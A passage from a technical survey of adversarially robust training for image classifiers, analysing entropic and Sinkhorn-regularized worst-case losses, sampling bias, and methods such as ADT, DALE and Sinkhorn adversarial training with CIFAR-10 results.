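| 0.01 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| Limit η → 0 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

At η = 0.1 the softened loss is already most of the true worst case, and at η = 0.01 the difference hardly matters.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose the loss is linear in them, starts at 0 and can rise by at most 5 within the ball, with every pixel value contributing equally. One pixel value then contributes at most 5/3,072, or about 0.0016. Under the uniform distribution on an ℓ∞ ball the pixel values are independent, so the softened maximum is a sum of 3,072 identical terms:

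$$3072\,\eta \log\frac{\sinh k}{k}, \qquad k = \frac{5}{3072\,\eta}.$$

| η | Softened loss | Expected loss under q\* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 0.001 | 1.25 | 2.33 |
| 0.0001 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| 0.00001 | 4.8 | 4.97 |
| Limit η → 0 | 5 | 5 |

The temperature that gave 82% of the worst case for two points gives 0.3% of it here. To gain most of the possible 5, the adversary must push nearly all the pixel values in the right direction at once, which happens in very little of the ball's volume. A uniformly random pixel value is in the most harmful twentieth of its range with probability 0.05, so all 3,072 are there with probability 0.05^3072, or about e^−9200. Confining the distribution to that region therefore incurs a penalty of about 9,200η. At η = 0.1 the penalty is 920, which far exceeds the gain of less than 5, but at η = 0.0001 it is only 0.92.

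In this example, η must be about 0.0004 for the softened loss to reach half of the worst case, and about 0.00004 for it to reach 90%. η has to be well below the worst-case loss divided by the number of pixel values that share it. *Unregularized limit of stochastic gradient method for Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization* (Tam Le, 2025) gives a more general bound on the gap between the softened and true maximum. The gap is at most a constant times η|log η|, and the constant grows with the dimension.

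Real networks are nonlinear, and some pixels matter more than others. If ten pixel values accounted for all of the worst-case loss of 5, η = 0.1 would give a softened loss of about 2.7. But adversarial perturbations at radius 8/255 typically combine small changes to many pixels, so the 3,072-pixel example is probably more representative. I expect a CIFAR-10 objective on this ball to need η around 10⁻⁴ or lower to resemble PGD training.

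### Other penalties on the same ball

Wang, Gao and Xie (2024), in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*, generalize the charge from KL to any φ-divergence, while keeping the hard limit on each perturbation. Let π₀ be the coupling that draws an image from the data and then a uniformly random point from its ball. The adversary chooses a coupling π that moves no image by more than ε, and pays

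$$\eta\, D_\phi(\pi, \pi_0) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\Big[\phi\Big(\frac{d\pi}{d\pi_0}\Big)\Big],$$

where φ is convex and φ(1) = 0. The charge is therefore zero for uniform noise. Their duality theorem reduces the problem to a single number μ for each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\inf_{\mu}\big\{\mu + \mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[(\eta\phi)^*(g(x') - \mu)\big]\big\}\Big], \qquad (\eta\phi)^*(s) = \sup_{t\ge0}\{st - \eta\phi(t)\}.$$

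The multiplier μ makes the adversary's density integrate to one. With φ(t) = t log t − t + 1, the minimizing μ is η log E_ν[e^{g/η}], and the expression becomes the log-exponential formula. The theorem is stated for losses that depend only on the moved point, but it carries over to TRADES because each image has its own reference distribution and its own maximization.

Other choices of φ give differently shaped distributions. For the quadratic function φ(t) = (t² − 1)/2, the density is max(g − μ, 0)/η, so the adversary puts no mass on perturbations with a loss below the threshold μ. At the steep point with η = 0.1, only the top 18% of the interval gets any mass, whereas the entropic density is positive everywhere. If φ is zero up to 1/α and infinite beyond it, the adversary spreads the image's mass evenly over the fraction α of the ball with the highest loss. This version does not approach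 the true maximum as η → 0, because α alone determines how concentrated the distribution can be.

Wang, Gao and Xie plot five such distributions for a loss with one input and recommend the entropic and quadratic penalties, noting that the quadratic one is numerically more stable at small η. One input is a poor guide to images here. The entropic penalty for confining the distribution to a share v of the ball is η log(1/v), while the quadratic penalty is η(1/v − 1)/2, which is far larger when v is tiny. In the 3,072-pixel example at η = 0.0001, the softened loss is about 0.15 with the quadratic penalty and 3.9 with the entropic one.

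They also work out what the objective amounts to when ε and η are both small:

- If ε/η goes to infinity, the adversary adds ε times the average dual norm of the loss gradient (‖∇g‖₁ for ℓ∞ perturbations), the same first-order term as in PGD training.
- If ε/η goes to zero, it adds $\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\eta\,\phi''(1)}$ times the average variance of ∇g·b, where b is a uniformly random point in the unit ball.
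- If ε/η tends to a constant, the added term is between these two.

The variance formula reproduces the pixel example's value of 0.014 at η = 0.1. But the theorem holds the image size and the loss fixed while ε and η shrink, so the ratio ε/η alone does not show which case applies to a given network. In the example, with ε = 8/255 and η = 0.001, the softened loss is only a quarter of the worst case, even though the ratio of about 31 looks large.

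Wang, Gao and Xie used a radius of 0.45 and a temperature of η = 0.9 in their MNIST experiments. If a linear loss depends equally on all 784 pixels and its worst case on an ℓ∞ ball is again 5, the softened loss at that temperature is about 0.006. Unless the losses in their networks were much larger or depended on far fewer pixels, the perturbations in those experiments were closer to random noise than to a worst-case attack.

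### The Sinkhorn robust objective

The same idea also works with a transport budget. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add an entropy term to the optimal-transport distance:

$$W_{c,\eta}(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi}\big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(z',z)] + \eta\, KL(\pi\,\|\,P\otimes\nu)\big\}.$$

The infimum is over couplings of P and Q. The reference measure ν now covers all possible destinations, not one ball, and P⊗ν pairs each starting point with a destination drawn independently of it. This is the Sinkhorn distance, and the Sinkhorn robust objective is the worst expected loss over all Q with $W_{c,\eta}(P,Q) \le \rho$. Its dual is

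$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\Big[\lambda\eta \log \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{f(z')-\lambda c(z',z)}{\lambda\eta}\Big)\Big]\Big]\Big\}.$$

This dual has the same form as the Wasserstein dual, but with a softened maximum of f − λc at temperature λη in place of the supremum. Subtracting λ times the budget constraint, as before, and applying the log-exponential formula to each data point gives an upper bound. Wang, Gao and Xie then prove that the bound is exact by constructing a distribution that stays within the budget and attains it.

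The temperature η has different units in the two problems. On the hard ball, it is measured in units of loss. In the Sinkhorn distance, it is measured in units of transport cost, which the multiplier λ converts into loss. The same value of η can therefore mean different things in the two problems.

The formula becomes more concrete when the cost is half the squared Euclidean distance and ν is ordinary volume. The factor exp(−c/η) is then proportional to a Gaussian density centred on the original image, with variance η for each pixel value, and the dual becomes

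$$\inf_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\bar\rho + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\lambda\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\eta I)}\big[e^{f(x')/(\lambda\eta)}\big]\Big]\Big\}.$$

Here $\bar\rho$ is the part of the budget that remains after accounting for the Gaussian noise. If it is negative, no distribution satisfies the constraint. If it is zero, the adversary can only add the noise. In the Wasserstein problem, by contrast, leaving the data unchanged uses none of the budget. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) describes a statistical drawback of this difference. Since the regularized distance from a distribution to itself is not zero, the regularized worst-case loss on the training data bounds only a proxy for the loss on the true distribution.

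The TRADES risk function needs one adjustment before it fits. The duality theorem requires a finite transport cost for almost every destination under ν. The triples of Bui and colleagues have an infinite cost for changing the fixed copy, so no single ν can satisfy this for all the images at once. Giving each image its own reference distribution over the moving copy avoids the problem, since the derivation treats images separately anyway. For a fixed λ, the loss on one image is then

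$$CE(p(x),y) + \lambda\eta\log\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathcal N(x,\eta I)}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\beta\,KL(p(x)\,\|\,p(x'))}{\lambda\eta}\Big)\Big],$$

up to a constant that does not affect training. Compared with the hard-ball version, Gaussian noise replaces uniform noise and λη replaces η.

The Gaussian version avoids much of the trouble with dimension. Suppose the loss is linear, f(x′) = a·x′. The adversary's best distribution is then a Gaussian centred at x + a/λ, still with variance η per pixel value. The shift a/λ is the step an unregularized adversary with the same λ would take. The softened gain is ‖a‖²/(2λ) for any temperature and number of pixels. The adversary only has to move its distribution, whereas on the hard ball it has to concentrate it in a corner to raise the loss substantially. η must be small enough for the classifier to tolerate noise with standard deviation √η in every pixel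 value.

### Where the worst-case mass goes

At the optimal multiplier λ\*, the Sinkhorn adversary sends the mass of each data point z to a distribution with density

$$\alpha_z \exp\Big(\frac{f(z')-\lambda^* c(z',z)}{\lambda^*\eta}\Big)$$

relative to ν, where α_z makes it integrate to one. The worst-case distribution Q is the average of these densities over the data. If ν is ordinary volume, Q has some mass everywhere.

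For n data points, the unregularized problem has a worst-case distribution supported on at most n + 1 points. Once λ is fixed, each data point usually has a single best destination, and at most one data point has to split its mass between two destinations to use up the budget exactly. When ν is continuous, the entropy term rules out any solution supported on finitely many points, because a single point has zero probability under ν and the KL divergence of a point mass from ν is therefore infinite. In plots by Wang, Gao and Xie, the few points in the Wasserstein worst-case distribution sit at the peaks of the Sinkhorn density.

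The reference measure is therefore part of the model, because it determines which destinations are possible. The limit η → 0 gives the worst case only over those destinations. If ν counts the points of a grid, for example, the adversary can only choose grid points. The reference for the starting points doesn't matter, since it changes the distance only by a constant. *Regularization for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2022) proves duality for a broader class of regularizers and shows that the regularized problem approximates the original one as the regularization vanishes.

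Wang, Gao and Xie consider the spread-out distribution an advantage, because real data often come from a continuous distribution and training against a worst case concentrated on a few points might protect against the wrong thing. This argument is good when the concern is sampling error or a gradual change in the data. It is weaker for adversarial examples, because an attacker who knows the model needs only one perturbation per image and has no reason to randomize. The 2024 paper describes its formulation as well suited to attacks that produce a continuous distribution, such as white noise.

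### Why sampled estimates are biased

To use the log-exponential formula, one has to estimate an average over the ball. The obvious method draws m random perturbations from ν and computes

$$\hat S_m = \eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{g(x'_i)/\eta}\Big).$$

The average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but the logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the expected value of the estimate is below the softened maximum. With a single sample, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the estimate is g(x′₁). Training with one sample per image is therefore the same as training on randomly perturbed images, whatever the temperature.

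For the steep point at η = 0.1, where the correct value is 2.59, the average estimate is 0 with one sample, 0.93 with two and 2.24 with ten. Once m is large, the bias is approximately

$$-\frac{\eta}{2m}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\nu(e^{g/\eta})}{\big(\mathbb{E}_\nu[e^{g/\eta}]\big)^2}.$$

The gradient used for training is also biased. It is a weighted average of the gradients at the sampled points, with weights proportional to $e^{g(x'_i)/\eta}$. This average is a ratio of two sums, and the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. Using more images per batch reduces the random error but not the bias, which shrinks only with more perturbations per image.

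In the 3,072-pixel example, a random perturbation typically changes the loss by about 0.05, and the largest change among 128 random perturbations averages about 0.13. The estimate cannot exceed the largest sampled loss, so at η = 0.0001 it would be about 0.13, when the correct value is 3.9. An accurate estimate would take on the order of e^7600 random perturbations. At η = 0.1 the bias is negligible, but the correct value is only 0.014. Gaussian noise also requires too many samples. If the noise has standard deviation 8/255 and the adversary shifts the image by 0.5 in ℓ2 distance, around e^127 samples are needed.

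The 2024 experiments used at most m = 128 perturbations per image for each gradient estimate. Wang, Gao and Xie prove, for general φ-divergences, that the bias in the objective falls in proportion to 1/m, but the proof assumes that the inverse distribution function of the loss has a bounded slope. A linear loss spread over two or more pixels violates this assumption, because the density of the loss under uniform noise falls to zero at the maximum. Their efficient sampling scheme, a multilevel Monte Carlo method, reduces the computation needed for a large m but not the bias at that m. The softened problem can't be easy at every temperature, because at a low enough temperature η it is nearly the original maximization, which is NP-hard for neural networks.

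Choosing η therefore involves a trade-off. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* splits the total error into a sampling error and an error due to the entropy term. Lowering η reduces the entropy error but generally increases the sampling error. *Regularized Robust Optimization with Application to Robust Learning* quantifies both errors and controls them by lowering the temperature and raising the number of samples together. This gives convergence in the limit, but the pixel example suggests that the number of samples required for images would be infeasible.

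One can also remove the logarithm. For any positive number A,

$$\log A = \min_\mu\{\mu + A e^{-\mu} - 1\},$$

and for a fixed μ the expression in braces is linear in A, so a sample average estimates it without bias. Yang, Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, derive a dual of this kind for a Sinkhorn distance with general f-divergences, another name for φ-divergences. But each image needs its own μ, and finding a good μ again requires samples with high loss.

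The remaining option is to draw perturbations from the worst-case density, as Wang (2025) does in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the draws are exact, the average of ∇_θ f at the sampled points is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the log-exponential objective, even with one sample per image. The paper instead writes the training objective as the expected loss under the worst-case density, whose gradient has a further term because the density changes with θ. Exact draws are not available for a neural network, so Wang approximates them with Langevin dynamics, which adds Gaussian noise to each step of gradient ascent on f − λc. This method uses gradients to reach the small region where the loss is high, which random draws from the ball almost never reach. At η = 0 the noise disappears, leaving the gradient ascent of Sinha and colleagues.

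## Training with perturbation distributions

Random samples from the ball almost never include the perturbations that raise the loss most, so a practical method has to steer its samples toward them, or its adversary will be close to random noise. Adversarial distributional training learns a distribution of perturbations for each image, while DALE, a 2021 method, adds noise to PGD. The Sinkhorn training methods range from reweighted Gaussian noise to Langevin sampling. Adversarial distributional training and DALE beat PGD training by roughly 1 to 4 points, but the gain is smaller against a well-tuned baseline. The two most recent papers on Sinkhorn training don't compare their methods with PGD training.

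### A learned distribution for each image

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, give each training image its own distribution q of perturbations δ inside the ball. The adversary maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim q}\big[CE(p(x+\delta),y)\big] + \eta\,H(q),$$

where H is the entropy. On a ball, entropy is a constant minus the KL divergence from uniform noise, so this is the softened problem behind the log-exponential formula, with q restricted to distributions that are easy to sample. The main version (ADT) uses

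$$\delta = \epsilon\tanh(m + s\,r), \qquad r\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

with a mean m and a spread s for every pixel value. The tanh function keeps each pixel within the radius.

To learn m and s, the algorithm draws five values of r, differentiates the loss through this formula and takes a gradient step. After seven such steps, it trains the classifier on perturbations from the learned distribution. The optimizer is Adam with both momentum settings at zero, so each step moves each parameter by 0.3 in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The search is therefore much like PGD with the gradient averaged over five noisy copies of the image.

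A version that needs less computation trains a second network, a generator, to output m and s directly. Its inputs are the image and two gradients of the classifier's loss, one at the clean image and one at a one-step adversarial example. In another version, the generator turns random noise into perturbations without an explicit density.

The experiments used η = 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with the printed objective, where the entropy is summed over 3,072 pixel values. In the linear pixel example, the best distribution at that temperature raises the loss by only 0.27 out of a possible 5, so the adversary should do little more than add noise. But when Dong and colleagues attacked a PGD-trained network with learned distributions, its accuracy fell to 49.97%, about the same as under 20-step PGD (50.03%). Perhaps the code averages the entropy over pixel values, which would make the effective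 temperature about 3 × 10⁻⁶, or perhaps the attack omitted the entropy term.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at radius 8/255 (0.031 for TRADES). The last column counts an image only if the classifier classifies it correctly under every attack in a set that includes PGD, a margin-based attack and an attack on internal features. All networks use the WideResNet architecture.

| Network and loss | Training | Clean | 20-step PGD | All attacks |
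|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, cross-entropy | PGD training | 86.91% | 50.03% | 48.26% |
| | ADT | 86.89% | 52.18% | 50.56% |
| | ADT with generator | 87.82% | 51.95% | 50.04% |
| WRN-34-10, TRADES loss, β = 6 | TRADES | 84.02% | 56.06% | 52.64% |
| | ADT | 84.66% | 57.71% | 54.21% |
| | ADT with generator | 84.85% | 57.67% | 54.09% |
| WRN-34-10, cross-entropy, tuned settings | PGD training | 86.41% | 54.52% | – |
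| | ADT | 86.49% | 55.43% | – |
| | ADT with generator | 87.27% | 54.88% | – |

ADT's advantage under 20-step PGD shrank from 2.2 points to 0.9 when both methods used a better training recipe with early stopping and a suitable weight decay. Changing the recipe and moving to the larger network improved PGD training by 4.5 points, about twice the 2.2 points gained by switching to ADT. On the smaller network, ADT also beat PGD training under all the attacks by 2.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.2 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. An attack that estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs gave a similar ranking on CIFAR-10 (56.3% for ADT, 54.4% for PGD training), which is evidence that ADT does not merely hide its gradients.

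The best test of whether the distribution helps is a comparison with an earlier method whose generator produces one perturbation per image. With the same classifier and generator architecture, the earlier method reached 48.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, 3.4 points below ADT with a generator. However, Dong and colleagues had to reimplement that method and could not reproduce its published results. Another useful control would be PGD training with the same 35 gradient computations per image that ADT uses, perhaps divided among several random starts.

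They also report that their perturbations are more diverse than those from PGD with random restarts, with an average ℓ2 distance between samples of 1.95, compared with 1.56 for PGD. This distance is a poor guide to entropy. Uniform noise from the same ball has the highest possible entropy, but two draws are only about 1.42 apart on average. Samples with most pixels near the edges of their ranges can be further apart.

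*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (ADT, NeurIPS 2020) has four reviews on its conference page. One reviewer objected that the PGD baseline was weak, since other work had reported about 56% robust accuracy with a smaller network, and that the results lacked error bars. The authors answered many of this reviewer's points, including the one about error bars. Another reviewer pointed out that ADT also trains against only one attack, although that attack operates on distributions. This reviewer supported acceptance but was unsure whether ADT would withstand new attacks, or why an entropy term should balance diverse and effective perturbations well. A third noticed that the generator version did about as well with η = 0. If so, much of the gain may come from averaging over samples or from the generator, and little from the entropy term.

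ADT is not a Wasserstein method. Dong and colleagues distinguish it from distributionally robust optimization because it models perturbations around each input rather than changes in the data distribution. One could rewrite its radius as a capped transport cost, as with PGD training, but the algorithm has no transport budget or multiplier.

### Closed-form densities and noisy PGD

In *Global-Local Regularization Via Distributional Robustness*, Phan, Le and colleagues (2022) start from optimal transport but consider the usual dual problem hard to train with deep networks. Their framework, GLOT-DR, has a closed-form solution instead. They apply it to adversarial robustness, semi-supervised learning and two problems in which the test data come from a different source than the training data.

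Training requires sampling from the perturbation density, even when that density has a closed form. For the softened TRADES loss at a low temperature, a good sampler has to find nearly the same perturbations that TRADES searches for.

In *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) derive a density differently, from the constraints that define the worst loss. The worst loss on a ball is the smallest number that is at least as large as the loss at every perturbation. Each perturbation therefore gives one constraint, and the multipliers on these infinitely many constraints form a density over the ball. Under a bound on the density's mean square, the best choice is max(ℓ − μ, 0)/γ, where ℓ is the loss, μ the threshold and γ the temperature. The quadratic penalty produces the same density. For a fixed positive γ, the expected loss is below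 the maximum unless the loss is flat at its peak, although Robey and colleagues describe the problem over such densities as equivalent to adversarial training.

Since μ and γ are unknown in practice, their algorithm, DALE, sets μ to zero and samples perturbations in proportion to the loss. Sampling exactly this way would give a very weak adversary. Suppose the linear loss in the 3,072-pixel example is 5 before perturbation and ranges from 0 to 10 on the ball. The average loss of the samples would then be about 5.0005.

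The actual updates are much stronger:

$$x' \leftarrow \Pi_{B_\epsilon(x)}\Big(x' + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big[\nabla_{x'}\log\ell(x') + \sqrt{2\alpha T}\,\xi\big]\Big),$$

where ξ is random noise from a Laplace distribution and T sets its strength. At T = 0 this is PGD, because the gradients of ℓ and log ℓ have the same sign. With a little noise, it is PGD in which some pixels occasionally step the wrong way. The sign function also means that the updates are no longer a standard Langevin sampler for the density in the derivation. (The paper's pseudocode leaves it out.)

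DALE also sets an upper limit κ on the average clean loss while minimizing the perturbed loss. A weight on the clean loss rises when the average is above κ and falls when it is below. The table shows results for a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the WideResNets above, on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

| Training | Clean | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.8% | 48.1% |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% |
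| MART | 78.9% | 49.8% |
| DALE, κ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% |
| DALE, κ = 1.0 | 82.1% | 51.7% |
| DALE, clean-loss weight fixed at 0.1 | 86.4% | 49.5% |
| DALE, clean-loss weight fixed at 1.0 | 84.5% | 45.8% |

Robey and colleagues attribute DALE's strong results to the adaptive weight, because none of ten fixed weights reached 50% accuracy under PGD. But robust accuracy rose almost steadily as they lowered the fixed weight from 1.0 to 0.1, the smallest value they tried, so an even smaller weight might have matched the adaptive one. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the noise, which would require ordinary PGD steps with the same adaptive weight.

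*Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization* also samples from a high-loss density and reports results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that are competitive with or better than those of several existing methods.

### Cheaper gradients for the Sinkhorn objective

Drawing the Gaussian noise in the Sinkhorn dual takes little compute, but each noisy copy requires a separate pass through the classifier. Wang, Gao and Xie compare two ways to estimate the gradient.

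The simple estimator draws 2^L noisy copies of each image and differentiates the logarithm of the average exponential. The multilevel estimator gets the same expected value, and so the same bias, with fewer copies on average:

1. Draw a level l between 0 and L, with a probability proportional to 2^−l.
2. Draw 2^l noisy copies and compute the simple gradient estimate from all of them.
3. If l is above 0, compute the estimate from each half of the copies and subtract the average of the two.
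4. Divide the result by the probability of having drawn level l.

The expected difference in step 3 is the change in the simple estimate when the number of copies doubles. Adding these changes over all levels gives the estimate with 2^L copies. For L = 7, the method draws about 4 copies on average instead of 128. It draws all 128 once in 255 times on average, but then multiplies the correction by 255, so a single update can be very noisy.

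For a convex, bounded loss that changes at a limited rate with the parameters, the multilevel method needs on the order of δ⁻² samples, up to logarithmic factors, to come within δ of the optimum, while the simple method needs on the order of δ⁻³. Both bounds assume convexity, which neural networks violate.

Finding the multiplier λ adds further computation. In each round of their search, Wang, Gao and Xie solve the whole training problem at two trial values of λ and discard a third of the interval. Narrowing the interval by a factor of ten takes six rounds, or at least twelve training runs. They avoid updating λ together with the parameters because its gradient estimate becomes unstable when λ is small. Alternatively, they suggest fixing λ and tuning it as a hyperparameter. Their experiments include inventory, portfolio and adversarial classification problems, and they report better out-of-sample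 results than Wasserstein and KL-based robust optimization.

### Nested stochastic gradient descent

In the dual of Yang and colleagues, which gives each image x its own number μ, the loss for one image is

$$\min_\mu\Big\{\mu + \lambda\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[\phi^*\Big(\frac{f_\theta(x')-\lambda c(x',x)-\mu}{\lambda\eta}\Big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

An inner loop improves μ, and an outer step then updates the classifier. The inner loop takes little compute because it changes only one number per image. Each noisy copy x′ gets a weight w, which is the derivative of φ\* at the quantity in parentheses. The classifier moves along the average of w∇f over the copies. Unlike Wang, Gao and Xie's analysis, the convergence proof doesn't require a convex or bounded loss.

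The experiments with classifiers used one noisy copy per image, which nearly removes the adversary. At the best μ, the weights average 1, so a single copy has weight 1 and the update is ordinary training on an image with Gaussian noise. The inner loop took only eight steps, so the weights may have differed somewhat from 1. Yang and colleagues don't include the obvious baseline, which is plain training with the same noise. They compare their method only with ordinary training without noise and with robust optimization based on an f-divergence, which can reweight existing examples but can't move them. They also used the χ² divergence, so the experiments don't test the entropic version.

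One classifier was a logistic regression on 250 features that a ResNet-50, pretrained on other images, had extracted from each CIFAR-10 image. The other was LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST. Both tests used 1,000 examples.

| Classifier and attack | Sinkhorn | f-divergence | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, clean | 76.7% | 77.6% | 70.8% |
| Logistic regression, ℓ∞ PGD, radius 0.2 | 67.9% | 50.0% | 33.6% |
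| LeNet, clean | 97.3% | 95.2% | 96.2% |
| LeNet, one-step attack, radius 0.3 | 89.5% | 55.4% | 73.0% |
| LeNet, ℓ∞ PGD, radius 0.2 | 84.9% | 80.6% | 55.8% |
| LeNet, ℓ2 PGD, radius 0.1 | 85.4% | 81.6% | 58.8% |

Yang and colleagues computed the perturbations on each model before training, so that they could test every method on the same images. An attacker with access to the trained classifier would choose different perturbations, so these accuracies don't measure adversarial robustness in the usual sense.

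The ℓ2 results also suggest an error in the test. A perturbation of radius 0.1, spread over the 3,072 values of these resized images, changes a typical pixel by less than 0.002. That could hardly lower an ordinary network's accuracy by 37 points, especially if an untrained network determined the perturbation's direction. Quadrupling the radius lowered accuracy by at most another 0.3 points. A difference in preprocessing between the clean and perturbed images might explain both results.

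### Keeping samples of the worst-case distribution

The 2025 algorithms of Wang use Langevin dynamics to sample from the worst-case density. For an image x, one step moves the current sample z to

$$z + \tau\Big(\frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_z f_\theta(z) - (z-x)\Big) + \sqrt{2\tau\eta}\,\zeta,$$

where τ is the step size and ζ is standard Gaussian noise.

The double-loop version takes many Langevin steps before each classifier update. The single-loop version stores at least one sample for every training image. For CIFAR-10, storing one sample per image takes about 0.6 gigabytes in single precision. When an image appears in a batch, its stored sample takes one Langevin step, and the classifier is updated using a running average of its gradients. At the end of training, the stored samples approximate the worst-case distribution, and users can inspect them or use them as stress tests.

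Langevin sampling can converge even if the loss has many peaks, whereas gradient ascent is only guaranteed to converge if λ is large, but sampling may be extremely slow. If the loss varies by at most B, the guaranteed convergence rate contains the factor $e^{-4B/(\lambda\eta)}$. For B = 5 and the paper's illustrative settings of λ = 20 and η = 0.1, this factor is about 1/22,000. Reducing λη from 2 to 0.1 shrinks it to $e^{-200}$. The theorem for the single-loop version also assumes infinitely many samples per image. The total computation that version needs to reach a gradient of size ϱ grows as ϱ⁻⁶, although the paper's introduction gives ϱ⁻⁴ for the number of iterations.

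Wang trained a small network with three convolutional layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tested it against ℓ2 gradient attacks. The only baseline was Wasserstein robust optimization without entropy. The paper plots the error rates but doesn't list them. On MNIST, the Sinkhorn method made fewer errors than the baseline at every attack size, and η = 0.1 worked best against small perturbations and η = 1 against large ones. On CIFAR-10, η = 0.01 improved on the baseline, but η = 1 reduced clean accuracy to 10%, which is chance level. At equilibrium, η = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every pixel value, which is as large as the whole range if pixels lie between 0 and 1.

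Even the successful CIFAR-10 setting probably didn't sample from the stated density. At η = 0.01, noise alone would give the perturbations an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5 at equilibrium. Wang tuned the regularization to keep perturbations to at most 4% of the average image norm, which is no more than 2.2 for pixels between 0 and 1. Unless the pixels had a larger scale, the samples must have stayed well short of equilibrium. If so, the experiment is better evidence for noisy gradient ascent than for the Sinkhorn objective.

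### Sinkhorn adversarial training

Despite its name, Sinkhorn adversarial training is not a way to solve the Sinkhorn robust objective. Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, generate perturbed images with ordinary 7-step PGD. They then add a penalty for the distance between the network's representations of the clean and perturbed batches:

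$$S(a,b) = W(a,b) - \tfrac12 W(a,a) - \tfrac12 W(b,b).$$

Here a and b are the two sets of representations, and W is an entropy-regularized transport cost. The subtracted terms make S zero when the sets are the same. Training minimizes this distance in representation space, whereas the Sinkhorn robust objective uses transport in image space to limit the adversary.

S compares whole batches, so it stays at zero if the images of a cat and a dog swap representations. The 2023 version of the coupling constraint has the same weakness. Bouniot and colleagues rely on cross-entropy on the perturbed images to keep the classes apart.

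On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, Bouniot and colleagues' method reached 49.3% accuracy under 10-step PGD at radius 8/255, compared with 46.3% for PGD training. Both were trained until convergence, but their method took 400 epochs and PGD training took 200. They also averaged accuracy over all radii up to 16/255, using an attack that finds the smallest successful perturbation. By that measure, their method scored 56.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 52.1% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100 it scored 27.8%, below the 30.2% of an earlier method that aligns only the means and covariances of the representations.

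### Cost and scale

The main computation in all these methods is forward passes through the classifier to compute the loss and backward passes to compute gradients. The table lists the number of passes per image for one weight update.

| Method | Classifier passes |
|---|---|
| PGD training, 10 steps | 11 |
| ADT | About 36 |
| ADT with generator | 3, plus the generator |
| DALE with 10 steps | 12 |
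| Sinkhorn gradient, 128 noisy copies | 128 |
| Sinkhorn gradient, multilevel, up to 128 copies | About 4 on average |
| Nested method with one noisy copy | 1 |
| Single-loop Langevin with one stored sample | 1 |
| Sinkhorn adversarial training | 9 |

Measured times are roughly consistent with these counts. Dong and colleagues found ADT nearly five times slower than 7-step PGD training, while the generator version was nearly twice as fast. A low count per update doesn't guarantee fast training, because noisy gradients or outdated samples may require more updates.

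None of the accuracies above come from AutoAttack, and no one has reported testing these methods at the scale of the best current robust models. The largest classifier in these experiments is the WRN-34-10 that Dong and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data. With the TRADES loss, it reached 54.2% accuracy under their own set of attacks, while the best model in Bunzel's count of the RobustBench leaderboard has 75.28% robust accuracy. ADT with a generator is probably the best candidate for a larger test, since it needs less computation than PGD training and has matched or beaten it on a WideResNet.

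## Combining perturbation with reweighting of examples

The methods so far move each training image or spread it over several perturbations, without changing its weight. Adding an information divergence to the transport cost lets the adversary also put more weight on the images that the classifier handles worst. Two groups have trained classifiers against such an adversary. One reports gains of about 2 points under AutoAttack, but the gain on CIFAR-10 is 0.2 points in the only comparison where the group ran the baseline itself. The other group's method reduces overfitting late in training but does not raise the best accuracy reached during training.

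### Why transport leaves the weights alone

A coupling assigns mass 1/n to each of the n training images. The adversary can move or split this mass, but the infinite transport cost of changing the label or the fixed copy keeps it tied to the original image. If a tenth of the training images show cats, so do a tenth of the perturbed ones.

A KL budget has the opposite limitation: the adversary can double the share of cats, but it can't perturb an image.

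Birrell and Ebrahimi (2023), in *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences*, let the adversary do both. It first reweights the data distribution P into an intermediate distribution R, then moves R to the final distribution Q. The optimal-transport-regularized divergence is the total cost of the cheapest such route:

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P) = \inf_R\big\{D(R\,\|\,P) + W_c(R,Q)\big\},$$

where D is a divergence such as KL. The training problem minimizes the worst expected loss over all Q with $D^c(Q\|P) \le \rho$, so reweighting and transport share one budget. Multiplying the transport cost by a constant changes the exchange rate between them. At one extreme the adversary can only reweight, and at the other, if the budget shrinks in step with the cost, it can only transport.

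### Deriving the weights

When D is the KL divergence and the multiplier λ is fixed, the adversary maximizes the expected loss minus λ times both costs. This problem separates into two steps.

1. Whatever weight an example z has, its best move is the one from the ordinary Wasserstein dual. It leaves a net loss of $\varphi_\lambda(z) = \sup_{z'}\{g(z') - \lambda c(z',z)\}$.
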